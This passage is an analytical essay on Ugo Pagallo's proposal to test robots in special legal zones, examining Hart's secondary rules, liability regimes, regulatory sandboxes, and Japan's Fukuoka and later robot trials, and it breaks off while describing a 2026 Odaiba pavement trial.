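# Ugo Pagallo on legal experiments and special zones for testing robots

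## Pagallo and the legal terms his proposal uses

Ugo Pagallo, a professor of jurisprudence at the University of Turin, argues that lawmakers who do not know how to regulate robots should let people test them in public, in limited areas and under special rules, before settling the permanent rules. His main example is the Tokku, a special zone where the Japanese government allows exceptions to national rules. Japan's Cabinet Office approved the first such zone for robots in November 2003. Pagallo sets out his proposal in a few pages, using terms from legal philosophy and the law of accidents, some of which have another meaning in EU policy documents.

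### Pagallo's work

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Pagallo graduated in law at Bologna in 1983, joined the Italian bar in 1986, took a doctorate in the philosophy of law at Padua in 1990 and has been a full professor at Turin since 2000. He published an article on robots, "Killers, Fridges, and Slaves", in 2011 and a book, *The Laws of Robots: Crimes, Contracts, and Torts*, in 2013. His later papers cite the book for two claims that the case for special zones relies on: that some liability rules make people cut back on risky activities, and that nobody has enough data on robot accidents to price the risk.

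Pagallo's 2016 paper, *Even Angels Need the Rules*, is mainly about robot ethics. He argued that even morally perfect robots would need legal rules in order to cooperate. He discussed the zones only briefly, near the end, where he turned to Japan for a way out of what he called the law's "deadlocks". A conference paper on the accountability of autonomous systems followed in 2017. In *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), Pagallo applied the zones to a dispute that began when the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". He would set aside full legal personhood for now, but he considers it an open, empirical question whether a robot could count as an accountable agent in contracts and business, and he proposes legal experiments to answer it. The 2018 paper also discusses a second method, competitive federalism, in which several states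 try different rules and compare the results.

Pagallo has also worked on policy. Syndicate's undated author biography, *Ugo Pagallo*, lists the Japanese government among the institutions he has collaborated with, but gives no project or date. Georgetown Law mentions his work with Atomium, the European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy, on AI4People, a European forum on the social effects of AI.

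The European Commission had two relevant expert groups at the same time, and Pagallo is documented as a member of the one on liability. The Commission set up this Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018. One of its two formations met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019, and the annex to the group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), lists Pagallo among that formation's sixteen members. The other group, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, was to propose ethics guidelines, and the European Commission (2018) scheduled its first meeting for 27 June of that year. The liability report cites Pagallo's 2018 paper in its discussion of legal personality for autonomous systems, which the group considered unnecessary. But the Commission had limited the group's recommendations to liability outside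 contracts and had excluded safety rules. Pagallo's membership is therefore good evidence that he advised on who should pay for robot accidents, but it doesn't show that the Commission took up his special zones.

### Primary and secondary rules

Pagallo draws on *The Concept of Law* (1961), in which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes primary rules, which govern what people may do, from secondary rules, which are rules about other rules. If a national statute bans delivery robots from pavements, the ban is a primary rule. If the statute also lets the transport ministry suspend the ban in one city for two years, that provision is a secondary rule because it gives the ministry a power over the ban.

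Secondary rules come in three kinds. Rules of recognition settle what counts as law. Pagallo's example is the constitution, and a judge can tell that the pavement ban is valid law by checking it against the constitution. Rules of adjudication settle who decides disputes, such as which court hears the case if a courier firm contests its fine. Rules of change allow somebody to make, alter or repeal primary rules. The ministry's power to suspend the ban is a rule of change, and Pagallo places the special zones in this category.

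Pagallo borrows Hart's terms but, as he acknowledges, not the rest of Hart's theory. In 2016 he used "secondary rules" to mean the rules that create, modify and suppress primary ones. The 2018 paper lists Hart's three kinds of secondary rules, then sets two of them aside. A reader who rejects Hart's general account of law can therefore still accept the proposal, which depends only on the everyday distinction between a rule and the power to change it.

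The primary rules that a test might help to choose are more varied than bans. Pagallo sorts them into four levels:

- legal duties on the people who design, make or use robots;
- design features that stop users from breaking the law, such as a robot that will not start outside its permitted area;
- rules on the legal effects of what a robot does, for instance whether a contract it negotiates is binding;
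- constraints built into the robot to govern its own behaviour, such as a fixed top speed.

Calling a special zone a rule of change is a little loose. A ministry that suspends the pavement ban will normally replace it with conditions, perhaps a speed limit and a human attendant, and these are primary rules. So a zone consists of a power and a temporary set of primary rules made under it. In *Experimental legislation concerning technological & governance innovation*, Heldeweg (2015) distinguishes factual experiments from legal ones. In a factual experiment, somebody does something, such as running a new technology, without intending to change the law. In a legal experiment, an authority deliberately changes the law on a trial basis. Pagallo's "legal experimentation" covers both, and a test may show a robot maker whether its machine can avoid pushchairs without showing the ministry whether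 a limit of six kilometres an hour is strict enough.

Heldeweg also uses the term "legally disruptive" for experiments that would break existing law without a special regime. The delivery robot on a pavement where it is banned is a clear example. A robot trial that existing law already permits does not need a zone.

### Liability and precaution

The expert group on liability gave an example that is useful for comparing the regimes. A robot is carrying heavy parts around a factory when its sensors malfunction. It strays from its path, leaves the building and runs into a passer-by on the street.

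Under liability for fault, the passer-by must show that somebody breached a duty of care and that this breach caused her injury. For example, the factory may have skipped maintenance or chosen a machine unfit for the task. If everyone took reasonable care, she has no claim on this basis. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought such claims were especially hard to prove when AI systems are involved, because there is no settled standard for how they should work and finding one bug in a long program can be slow and expensive.

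Under strict liability she need not prove that anyone was careless, only that the risk for which the law imposes liability came about and hurt her. The factory pays even if its staff did everything right, and may then try to recover the money from others who contributed to the risk, such as the robot's producer. Legislators have used strict liability since the nineteenth century for new and risky technologies, including trains, motor vehicles and nuclear power, often with a cap on damages and compulsory insurance. Pagallo takes its economic rationale from the American jurist Richard Posner, who argues that strict liability controls accidents by making people scale back dangerous activities.

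Pagallo lists immunity as another possibility. His example is the criminal-law principle that there is no crime without a criminal statute. If no statute covers what happened in the street, nobody is guilty of an offence, though the passer-by may still win damages in a civil court.

The precautionary principle applies earlier, before anyone has been harmed. A ministry follows it when it keeps robots off the pavement because it cannot rule out an accident of this kind. Pagallo regards both strict liability and precaution as methods of accident control, with strict liability reducing an activity and precaution aiming to prevent it. He thinks both can hinder the testing of robots. Experiments can be compatible with precaution, however. Heldeweg expects a permit for an experiment to include conditions that deal with uncertain risks, and he sees such conditions as a way to meet the principle's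 demands.

Pagallo's position on strict liability is in tension with the report of the group he belonged to. The group recommended strict liability for those who operate robots in public spaces, at least for machines above a certain weight and speed, and named AI-driven delivery robots as candidates. (It was more doubtful about surgical and industrial robots that stay in a confined place.) These are the machines a city might want to test. The group considered the worry that strict liability deters research, but answered that unsettled liability deters it even more, since a clear statute at least defines the risk and helps make it insurable. Pagallo's 2016 paper contains the obvious objection that nobody can work out the premium without data on accidents.

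The law also treats permission to test separately from liability for harm, so lifting a ban does not by itself change an injured person's claim. Italy's 2018 decree on testing automated vehicles on public roads requires applicants to prove they have sufficient liability insurance. France's decree on experiments with automated vehicles, issued the same year, relied on its existing 1985 traffic accident law. Germany deliberately kept the strict liability of a vehicle's keeper when it adapted its Road Traffic Act to automated vehicles. If strict liability is what discourages testing, a zone that suspends only traffic rules will not solve the problem.

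### Special zone, living lab, regulatory sandbox, experimentation clause

Pagallo describes the Tokku as "a form of living lab", but a living lab in EU policy is rather different. People often confuse both terms with the regulatory sandbox and the experimentation clause. The table follows the European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023), a guidance document for regulators and innovators, for the three EU terms, and Pagallo for the special zone.

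| Term | What is limited | Is a legal duty lifted? | Who supervises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special zone (Tokku) | Place. Pagallo gives no time limit and no closed list of participants | Yes, under particular national laws | The Cabinet Office approved the first zone; Pagallo names no supervisor for single tests |
| Living lab | No fixed limit: the duration varies, and access depends on the project | Rarely | No authority is required; regulators may join some activities |
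| Regulatory sandbox | Time (strictly), scope, and participants, by eligibility criteria. No common site | Sometimes | A competent authority, always |
| Experimentation clause | Whatever the clause, or the authority using it, lays down | It can be: the clause gives an authority the flexibility | The authority that implements or enforces the law in question |

Users play a distinctive role in living labs in the EU sense. Residents of a street might live with a delivery robot for some months and help its makers redesign it, while the makers learn whether people accept the robot and how it affects life on the street. Pagallo's comparison partly holds, since he too wants ordinary people to meet robots in open surroundings outside the laboratory. But it fails on regulation, the point that matters most to him. He calls the Japanese zones highly deregulated, whereas living labs seldom come with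 relaxed rules. Setting up a living lab would not by itself make it legal to test a robot on a pavement where the law bans it.

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests its product with real customers under a plan it develops with a competent authority, which monitors the test. According to the European Commission, a sandbox must involve the authority but need not include an exception from the law. A robot firm could therefore spend a year in a sandbox with the pavement ban fully in force and receive only advice from the authority on how existing law applies to its machine. This difference is the easiest to miss when people call the Tokku an early sandbox. A sandbox also applies to selected participants anywhere in the country, whereas a zone applies to an area.

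In November 2020 the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states meet, described experimentation clauses as legal provisions that allow authorities, case by case, a degree of flexibility in testing innovative technologies, products, services or approaches. The EU directive on the marketing of cereal seed, for example, has a clause that allows temporary experiments to look for better alternatives to some of the directive's own provisions. If a sandbox involves an exception from legislation, the Commission requires an experimentation clause as its legal basis. A clause that lets an authority set a rule aside is also what Hart calls a rule of change, so of the four terms it is the closest to what Pagallo means when he classes special zones as secondary rules.

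One project can fit all four descriptions, which helps explain the confusion. The provision that lets the ministry suspend the pavement ban is an experimentation clause, and the city where the ministry uses it is a special zone. If the ministry admits three firms for a year and monitors them under an agreed plan, it is running a sandbox. If residents help shape the robots, the city is also a living lab. The Commission concedes that the lines between its categories are not always clear in practice.

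## The argument for testing robots under special rules

In 2016 Pagallo divided the legal problems that robots cause into loopholes and deadlocks. A loophole is a gap in the law, where a robot does something that no rule covers. A deadlock arises when existing rules stop people from learning which rules would be better.

Pagallo's example of a loophole comes from criminal law. In May 2014 the venture capital firm Deep Knowledge appointed a program called Vital to its board to predict successful investments. Pagallo imagines such a program making a bad evaluation that leads to the company's fraudulent bankruptcy. A court could not convict the human directors of fraud because they never intended it, and most legal systems would have to change their law before anyone could charge the company or the machine. Judges may fill gaps in civil law by analogy, but they may not create crimes that way,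 so a legislature would have to pass a new primary rule.

In a deadlock a new primary rule is no help, because lawmakers do not yet know what it should say. They face an unfamiliar machine, restrict it to be safe, and thereby prevent the tests that would show whether the restriction was sensible. Pagallo's way out is to use the rules of change. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

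1. Robots that learn behave unpredictably in open surroundings, so laboratory tests are not enough.
2. Strict liability and precautionary rules discourage tests outside the laboratory.
3. Without such tests there are no data on how probable harm is or what it costs, so nobody can set insurance premiums or liability rules properly.
4. Rules of change can permit limited tests, and the results can guide the choice of primary rules.

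The premises are not equally well supported.

### Unpredictable behaviour outside the laboratory

Pagallo stresses that robots pick up knowledge and skills from the people and places around them. Two robots of the same model can behave quite differently depending on how people train and treat them, so a manufacturer's laboratory test of one does not show how the other will come to behave. Weng, Sugahara and colleagues (2015) give a more practical reason in *Intersection of “Tokku” Special Zone, Robots, and the Law*, the study behind Pagallo's account of Japan. They think it unreasonable to ask a company to build robots for open surroundings while forbidding it to test them there during development.

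The evidence of danger is weaker. Pagallo cites 77 robot accidents in the United Kingdom in 2005, in which machines crushed people, hit them on the head or poured molten aluminium over them. These accidents show that robots can hurt people, but they sound like factory accidents. A factory is not an open environment, and the figure is no evidence that the machines had learned anything.

One can also object that there are steps between the laboratory and the street. A company can build a mock pavement, hire pedestrians and find many faults without exposing the public to them. The reply is that a mock pavement contains only the situations its builders thought of. That seems right, and it means that public tests must come at some stage, though not that they should come early. A cautious ministry would also cite the same unpredictability as its reason for keeping robots off the pavement. Unpredictability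 favours a test over a ban only if someone can keep the test small and stop it quickly.

### Rules that discourage tests

Pagallo describes a vicious circle in which the more effective strict liability rules are, the less people can test their robots. His example is the drone regulation that the Italian Civil Aviation Authority, ENAC, issued in July 2015 and revised that December. He objects to its extreme detail. Pagallo (2016) borrowed an old joke about computer security in *Three Lessons Learned for Intelligent Transport Systems that Abide by the Law*, writing that the only legal drone would be one switched off, set in concrete and locked in a lead-lined room with armed guards.

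Pagallo's example has problems. He describes ENAC's rules as regulations and prohibitions on the use of drones, so they may illustrate the drawbacks of precaution, but they do not show that strict liability stops tests. He also gives no figure for flights or projects that the rules prevented. In the same paper, he says that drones should still count as an ultra-hazardous activity, as aviation did in the 1930s, which is a fairly good reason for a regulator to be strict. He could answer that strict rules for ordinary use make exceptions for testing necessary, but that is a weaker claim than saying there is a vicious circle.

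A trial held in Italy five years before the drone rules is a better test of the premise. From 15 June to 7 August 2010, people in Peccioli, a Tuscan town of about 5,000, could phone for a robot called DustCart to collect their rubbish. According to Lab News' *Robot for rubbish collection*, two of the robots were in use. The roboticist Paolo Dario, whose institute in Pisa ran the trial, reported in *Autonomous Systems and Robot Companions* (2012) that they made 402 collections and travelled 120.6 kilometres over 47 days of service, for 24 families and 10 businesses. The robots and the public did each other no damage.

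The institute already had an insurance policy that covered research with its prototypes anywhere in the world. Because the Peccioli trial was unusual, the insurer asked for an extra 850 euros for the two months, or about two euros per collection. The policy covered liability for what the robots did, but not damage to the robots. Dario concluded that insurers would take the risk at "a very acceptable price".

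The trial counts against the claim that liability keeps robots off the streets. It went ahead even though none of the measures that Dario describes reduced what an injured person could claim. But it did need special measures. The robots could not give way to cars, so they travelled in a yellow lane painted on the left of the road, with three stops in each street to keep traffic from backing up, and signs warned drivers. The town also helped with the legal authorisations. Italy's traffic code had no clear category for a vehicle with no driver, so there was a loophole as well as a deadlock.

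The Peccioli trial therefore supports Pagallo's view that exceptions are needed, but it undermines his reason for them, because the obstacle was the rules of the road rather than strict liability. A willing town could get round those rules by local arrangement, without a national system of zones. Not every company will find such a town (Peccioli had worked with Dario's institute since 1995), and we can't infer from a successful trial how many others never began. Still, Pagallo needs an example of a test that strict liability prevented, and he does not give one.

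The trial is better evidence for testing in public. When Dario's team asked users about the service's shortcomings, the most common answer was traffic. Laboratory tests would probably not have shown how badly a robot lane fits into a narrow medieval street.

### Missing data on harm

In *When Morals Ain’t Enough* (2017), Pagallo applies his point about insurance premiums to any new form of accountability that depends on knowing the level of risk. In 2018 he recalled a US Navy-sponsored study that conceded the data might have to come from the first deaths. He found this intolerable for military robots and even less acceptable for civilian ones.

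The insurer in Peccioli did set a premium, although it had very little experience of robots on public streets. Insurers can guess when the stakes are small, but they would find it harder to price the same risk for ten thousand robots in a large city. The premise is best read as a claim about that larger scale.

A small test might not supply the missing data. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips in a special zone without an accident, and that the trips are independent and each carries the same risk of an accident, *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which is still about 5% if *p* is 3 in 1,000. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any accident rate up to about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a city with 1,000 deliveries a day would average about three accidents a day.

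By the same calculation, Peccioli's 402 collections are consistent with an accident rate as high as about 7 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 collections without an accident, or about 96 years at Peccioli's average of eight or nine a day. A record with no accidents also provides no data on how much an accident costs.

Pagallo's own starting point raises a further difficulty. If robots change as they learn, the trips are not independent and the risk does not stay the same, so last year's record is a poor guide to how a robot will behave next year. The data therefore become less useful as robots become more unpredictable, even though we need them more.

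A defender of the zones can reply that testers can also count near misses, emergency stops and moments when a human operator has to take over. These are far more common than accidents, and a few weeks of testing may produce plenty of them. This is a good reply on safety, because these events show engineers and officials where the problems are. But an insurer could not set a premium from them alone, because someone would still have to work out how many near misses correspond to one injury.

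### From test results to rules

Pagallo expects tests in open surroundings to give lawmakers what they need for rational decisions. Across his papers, the things he thinks they would learn are:

- how robots react in various settings, and whether they meet people's needs there;
- how people might lose control of robots, and how to keep them in check;
- what the public finds acceptable and comfortable;
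- how to handle the legal side of testing, including permits, consent to the use of personal data, and insurance.

This information is useful, but testing a robot does not necessarily test a rule, as Heldeweg's distinction between factual and legal experiments shows. For example, if every delivery robot in the zone has a human attendant, the ministry learns little about whether the law should require one.

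In *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products* (2021), Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong described how authorities can test a rule itself, often by applying it to one group and keeping another as a control. Pagallo's zones exempt companies from existing rules so that they can try out products. But his conclusion is about which primary rules to choose, and a comparison with a control group would help support it.

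This objection does not defeat the argument, because regulators also learn from product tests, as Philipsen and colleagues point out. For example, they can see a product's side effects before they decide how to regulate it. A ministry could learn more by setting different conditions in two similar districts, but somebody has to plan that comparison in advance, and lifting a ban in one place is not enough.

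### Robots as accountable agents

Pagallo wants to extend the tests well beyond traffic rules, to negligence and even new kinds of criminal act. His most developed suggestion concerns who pays when a robot causes damage. In Roman law, the head of a household could grant a slave or a son money or property, the *peculium*, with which to do business. People who dealt with the slave or son could make claims against the peculium, and the head of the household did not risk everything he owned. Pagallo proposes a digital peculium, a fund attached to the robot to pay for damage it causes.

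Pagallo has shared self-driving cars in mind. If one hits a cyclist, the designer, manufacturer, operator and passenger may each blame another. Under fault rules, the cyclist may wait years while lawyers sort this out. With a digital peculium, the car's own fund pays her. Pagallo compares it to the public funds that Italy and many other countries have for victims of road accidents.

A car with such a fund would be what Pagallo calls an accountable agent, which can establish rights and obligations in civil law without being a legal person. He points out that the European Union operated for almost two decades without legal personhood. He sets aside full personhood for robots because current machines are not self-conscious, have no human-like intentions and cannot suffer. He thinks these facts do not settle whether a robot should be an accountable agent. That status concerns the efficiency of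 business rather than the dignity of the machine, so he leaves the question to experiment.

This argument is persuasive up to a point. A city could give half the cars in a car-sharing fleet their own funds, cover the other half with ordinary insurance, and count how many victims received payment and how long they waited. But those counts would not settle whether the owner should pay the rest when a car's fund is too small to cover a serious injury, because that is a question of fairness between owners and victims.

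Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, in a 2017 article that Pagallo discusses at length, warned that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability and that a robot with an empty account could not compensate anyone it harmed. Pagallo replies that registries, insurance policies and funds are meant to prevent this, and that testing is again the way to find out whether they do. But the accidents most likely to empty a fund are rare and severe, so a small trial will probably not include any.

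### Competitive federalism

A single zone shows what happens under one set of rules. To compare several sets, Pagallo turns to competitive federalism. He takes the idea from Justice Louis Brandeis's opinion in the US Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In *AI features, legal futures* (2017), he lists it with the special zones among the secondary rules.

His main example is American law on self-driving cars. In June 2011 Nevada became the first state to authorise them on public roads. Seven states had passed laws on them by 2016, and 21 states and the District of Columbia by February 2018. By then the House of Representatives had also passed the Self Drive Act, a bill for a federal framework. Pagallo left open whether the Senate would follow.

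He admits three limits. Companies that sell in many places may find it too expensive to design for each set of rules, and so follow the strictest one everywhere. The rules may become fragmented, with authorities failing to coordinate. And the competition is only provisional, since its purpose is to help lawmakers find a rule for the whole federation. The first limit most weakens the idea as an experiment, because if every manufacturer builds its cars for the strictest state, the more permissive states produce no separate evidence about the effects of their own rules.

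### Disagreement, equal treatment and bystanders

In November 2016 Pagallo conceded that neither the Japanese zones nor American competitive federalism guarantees a single right answer about the primary rules. After an experiment, people may still disagree about the law's purpose, or agree on the purpose but differ over the means. For instance, they might all want to soften strict liability, while some put data protection first and others transparency. In such cases he recommends tolerance and reasonable compromise.

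This concession is significant because Pagallo says in the same paper that the more we disagree about primary rules, the more helpful the rules of change can be. That is plausible when people disagree because they lack facts. But testing more deliveries will not resolve a disagreement about how to weigh a pedestrian's safety against a cheaper delivery.

Legal experiments also raise a problem of equal treatment. As Philipsen and colleagues observe, an experiment gives a few companies a legal regime that their competitors do not have, and it has to stay small because nobody yet knows the product's side effects. If more companies apply than the experiment can take, the authority has to choose among them. A zone open to any company willing to test there avoids some of this unfairness but still favours companies that can afford to come.

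People who live in the zone or walk through it have a different complaint, which is that they may not have chosen to take part. The families in Peccioli chose to use DustCart, but a pedestrian in the same street did not. The organisers held public meetings and put up signs about the robots and their cameras. This is more or less what Philipsen and colleagues recommend when they ask governments to announce experiments in advance, limit their length and protect third parties. But a sign only informs passers-by, who can refuse the risk only by taking another street. When Pagallo mentions consent in this connection, he means formal consent to the processing of personal data, which he lists among the requirements that often obstruct research.

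Asking every pedestrian for permission would be impractical, but a government can keep strict liability in force for test robots, so that the people they injure can count on compensation. Pagallo says this rule discourages tests. Judging by the additional insurance premium in Peccioli, though, keeping it in a small trial need not cost much.

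## What happened in Japan's robot zones

Pagallo relies on a paper by Weng and three colleagues for his account of the Japanese zones. One of the four, Atsuo Takanishi, ran the Waseda University laboratory that carried out the best-known trials, and he and two of the others had already written a report on those trials in 2005. Fukuoka's city hall and the council that managed the zone gave them unpublished figures. When Weng and his colleagues call the results of the zones fruitful, they are partly judging their own work, so it helps to compare their account with government documents.

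### How the Fukuoka zone worked

Japan passed its Law on Special Zones for Structural Reform in 2002 to revive local economies, and testing robots was only one of its uses. A local authority draws up a plan and asks for an exception to a particular national rule. If the exception works in the zone, the government can extend it to the whole country.

Fukuoka Prefecture and the cities of Fukuoka and Kitakyushu submitted a *Plan for a Special Zone for Structural Reform*, which the Cabinet Office approved on 28 November 2003. The zone covered both cities in full. The three authorities wanted to test robots in shopping streets, in hospitals and on the square outside city hall, where the robots would have to cope with steps and a moderate flow of people.

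In 2003 the police could not let Takanishi's laboratory take a two-legged robot onto a public road, because traffic law had no rules for such a machine. The zone got round this with a special measure on road tests that used an existing permit. Under Article 77 of the Road Traffic Act, people who want to use a road in a way that seriously affects traffic, such as for a festival or film shoot, need a permit from the local police chief. Each prefecture's public safety commission decides which activities the permit covers. The special measure called for the commission to add tests of walking or moving robots, and the laboratory could then apply much as festival organisers do.

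The police had to consider the nature of the test, what the robot could do and the traffic nearby. If the robot was to use a pavement or cycle lane, they also looked at its size, weight and speed, the chance of an accident, how badly it might injure someone, and how the applicant would prevent this. The robots had to obey traffic rules as far as they could. On a road without a clear pavement, they had to follow the rules for ordinary vehicles.

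### The legal issues in the other zones

Pagallo lists five places and the legal issue that came up in each. The last column adds what Weng and colleagues report about them.

| Place and year | Legal issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuoka, 2003 | Road traffic | The police had no rule under which a walking robot could use a public road |
| Kansai, 2005 | Radio | Researchers tested a Segway and a remotely operated wheelchair, with an exemption from certification for 5 GHz radio, and found that buildings could block the signal |
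| Kyoto, 2008 | Privacy | A humanoid robot carried shopping baskets for elderly people in a supermarket, in a project on robots that collect data over a network |
| Tsukuba, 2011 | Safety and tax | A centre certified the safety of personal-care robots, and companies had to fix number plates to their test robots as tax licences |
| Sagami, 2013 | Motorway traffic | Nissan drove an autonomous Leaf between two junctions of an expressway |

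Robots raised legal questions in all of these places, which supports Pagallo's view that tests bring legal problems to light, but only some of the cases were experiments with the rules themselves. Fukuoka and Kansai each had an exception to a rule. The supermarket trial took place indoors, and Weng and colleagues mention no exemption for it. (They also date the Kyoto project to 2009.) In Tsukuba, the tax plate was an extra duty, and the certification centre helped to apply safety standards.

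### The Waseda trials and the fall of WABIAN-2R

Takanishi's laboratory tested two robots in Fukuoka City between 2004 and 2007. WL-16RII was a pair of legs with a waist, about 1.2 metres high and weighing 52 kilograms, which its makers hoped to develop into a walking wheelchair. WABIAN-2R was a complete humanoid, 1.5 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms. The first series of tests ran from 7 July to 21 December 2004. Over the years the sites included the steps of a shopping mall, a zebra crossing in a shopping street, the stairway of a shrine, a bridge and the ruins of Fukuoka Castle. According to Weng and colleagues, these were the world's first tests of two-legged robots on public roads.

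In 2007 the team took WABIAN-2R to the paving around a television company's building to test it on uneven ground. It walked on smooth and bumpy tiles, both on level ground and on slopes of up to five degrees. It fell over on a bumpy stretch that sloped down by two to five degrees.

The robot's software planned its steps before each walk, and a stability controller used sensor data to correct its balance as it walked. To its designers' surprise, the robot fell on the sloping tiles despite these corrections. Weng and colleagues mention no injury but ask who would have been liable if the robot had landed on somebody. They think lawyers could describe the controller's behaviour in two ways.

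If the behaviour was a function of the product, the fall was a malfunction and the manufacturer would be liable, but it would be difficult for the injured person to show that the robot was defective. Makers of industrial machines follow a three-step international standard: they design out hazards, add guards, and tell users about the remaining risks. In a factory, the first two steps deal with most of the danger. On a street, designers cannot foresee every surface, so more depends on what they tell the user, and nobody had settled how much they must say. If the manual warned against sloping tiles, the manufacturer might argue that the user was to blame.

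If the behaviour was the machine's decision, someone else must be liable for it, because a robot cannot be. Weng and colleagues suggest treating such a robot rather like a pet, whose owner pays for the harm it does. Describing the behaviour as the machine's decision could therefore move the cost from the manufacturer to the owner.

The first description seems more natural for this fall. The controller was correcting a walk that the software had planned in advance, and we would not normally say that a car's stability control made a decision when the car skids. The second becomes more plausible for the robots Pagallo has in mind, which choose where to go or learn from the people around them. The same laboratory had developed and was operating WABIAN-2R, so either description would have led to much the same defendant. The test raised the question of liability but could not show which answer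 works better.

WL-16RII raised a harder case when it carried a person up the steps of the shopping mall. If it had fallen, the passenger, the operator and the manufacturer might all have disputed the cause. Weng and colleagues propose a recorder like an aircraft's black box, which would store data on the robot and its surroundings. Pagallo hopes for this kind of practical lesson, although someone could have thought of the recorder without the Fukuoka tests.

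### What lawmakers learned

The best evidence for Pagallo is that the government replaced the special measure with nationwide rules after little more than two years of using it in a few zones, including Gifu from May 2004 and Osaka from 2005. The National Police Agency issued the new rules on 23 January 2006, and from then on people could apply for a permit to test a robot on a public road anywhere in Japan. Weng and colleagues say that extensive testing had convinced the government that the change was necessary.

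But the 2006 rules covered only testing. They did not settle how a robot may use the road after testing or who pays if it hurts someone, which are matters for the primary rules that Pagallo wants experiments to inform. Under the 2006 rules, the police also had to weigh much the same things as before: the nature of the test, the robot's abilities and the surrounding traffic. The officials seem to have learned that the permit system was workable, which is useful, but Weng and colleagues don't identify any trial result that changed the criteria.

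The change also made the zone less important. When WABIAN-2R fell in 2007, a test like that no longer had to be in a special zone to get a permit. That year Shinichi Yuta, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, started a yearly challenge for autonomous robots in real surroundings, and about 280 teams had taken part by 2011. Tsukuba did not yet have its robot zone, so these teams relied on the nationwide rules.

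In Fukuoka, the three authorities expected about 10 experiments in the first year and about 250 in ten years. Weng and colleagues report that the local police had issued 22 road permits since 2003. These permits can't be compared directly with the expected experiments, because one permit can cover many runs at several sites, as Waseda's 2004 series suggests. The authorities also planned experiments in hospitals and shops, which would not need a road permit. And the figure of 22 comes from Fukuoka City Hall documents, so it may leave out Kitakyushu. Still, few groups seem to have used the public roads. The applicants that Weng and colleagues name are three university laboratories, a research institute and one robot company, tmsuk.

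The authorities' other targets were mostly economic. They hoped for about 100 new robot businesses, 1,900 jobs, 50 robots in practical use and an extra 45 billion yen in shipments. (Weng and colleagues give the last figure as 450 billion.) The authorities also expected the findings to help with safety standards, a registration system and a compensation system for robots. This is close to Pagallo's argument, and they wrote it thirteen years before his paper on the zones. But none of their eight targets measured whether any such rule was made.

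The lack of results weakens Pagallo's argument most on compensation. He argues that tests supply the data insurers need. But Weng and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a rational insurance policy for robots in road tests had been an open question ever since the Fukuoka zone began, more than a decade earlier. Opening a zone was not enough to settle the question, perhaps because there were too few tests, or perhaps because nobody collected the data in a form that insurers could use.

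### How deregulated were the zones?

Pagallo calls the zones "highly deregulated". Weng and colleagues also use the word "deregulation", but the measure they describe is modest. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary, *Special Zone for Robot Development and Practical Testing*, lists only one exception for Fukuoka, easier permission for robots to walk or move on public roads. In an early summary of its work for the zones, the National Police Agency described the change as clarifying that walking tests required a permit. So robots in the zone needed police permission, and the police could attach conditions. Weng and colleagues considered the Japanese measure more cautious than the American approach to Google's self-driving cars.

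They also claim that a zone can shield companies from litigation. Testing might reduce later legal claims by showing a company what to fix, but the special measure they describe doesn't change anyone's liability.

This makes Fukuoka a better model for cautious regulators than Pagallo's description suggests, because it shows that a government can open public roads to robots while keeping control of each test. But it is a weaker example for his argument, because Fukuoka did not relax strict liability and so provides no evidence of what happens when a government does.

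Weng and colleagues worried about zones with too little law. They called the special zone a "double-edged sword" and cited the science-fiction film *Vice*, in which a businessman opens a resort where customers can do whatever they like to robots that look and feel human. They feared that someone might misuse a zone to encourage unwanted relationships between people and robots. The example resembles nothing in Fukuoka, where the police approved each road test, and is more relevant to their suggestion that legislators set aside isolated areas for robots that raise strong ethical objections. In *Towards Integrated Governance for Intelligent Robots* (2017), Weng still saw the zones as a way to find unexpected risks before robots go into use, but he thought that revising existing laws was not enough and wanted new ones on robot safety and on how people may treat humanoids.

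### From Segways to delivery robots

A second special measure dealt with robots that people ride. In 2004 a Tokyo court had fined Segway's distributor 500,000 yen because the machine had neither a vehicle inspection certificate nor compulsory insurance. A rider therefore needed both a road permit and a machine that satisfied the law on vehicles. In January 2010 the government decided to allow tests of these machines on certain roads in special zones, and the city of Tsukuba applied. The National Police Agency's *Materials for the Growth Strategy Hearing* (2010) lists models by Toyota, Honda and Suzuki among the candidates. The tests again required a road permit and safety measures.

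The government then relaxed this measure in stages. From December 2012, testers of robots with a top speed below 10 kilometres an hour no longer had to put up signs marking the test boundary. In 2015 the government planned to open the permits to companies outside the zones. According to the transport ministry's *Publication of the New Special Regulatory Measure*, a company would need an approved business plan under a 2013 law on industrial competitiveness, a local authority willing to cooperate, and a realistic prospect of agreement from residents and road users. This scheme is closer to a regulatory sandbox than the Tokku is, because permission depends on a company's plan rather than a designated area.

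Delivery robots are the clearest case of tests being followed by a permanent rule for ordinary use. Companies first tested them under road permits. In February 2023, Gulf News showed one of these robots in Fujisawa, near Tokyo, asking pedestrians to let it through. Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2022, and from April 2023 operators of small, remotely controlled vehicles only had to notify the public safety commission before using the road. Robots outside this category would still need a permit for tests, the Kagoshima police explained in a 2023 notice.

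This case is a better example for Pagallo than the 2006 rules because the new rule governs everyday deliveries. A transport ministry official said in April 2026 that the ministry had first relaxed vehicle standards for tests, then extended the relaxation to the moped class, and finally stopped treating the robots as vehicles once traffic law treated them like pedestrians. The official did not say which results had influenced the final rule. The tests did not depend on a special zone, so they are better evidence for legal experimentation than for the Tokku.

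### Walking robots in 2025 and 2026

The new category did not help robots with legs. In the Regulatory Reform Council's *Minutes of the Ninth Digital and AI Working Group* (2026), Yoko Sasaki, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, described a recent trial in Tokyo's Odaiba district. Her institute had invited companies to run robots on the public pavements, and the companies offered 16 wheeled robots and six four-legged ones.

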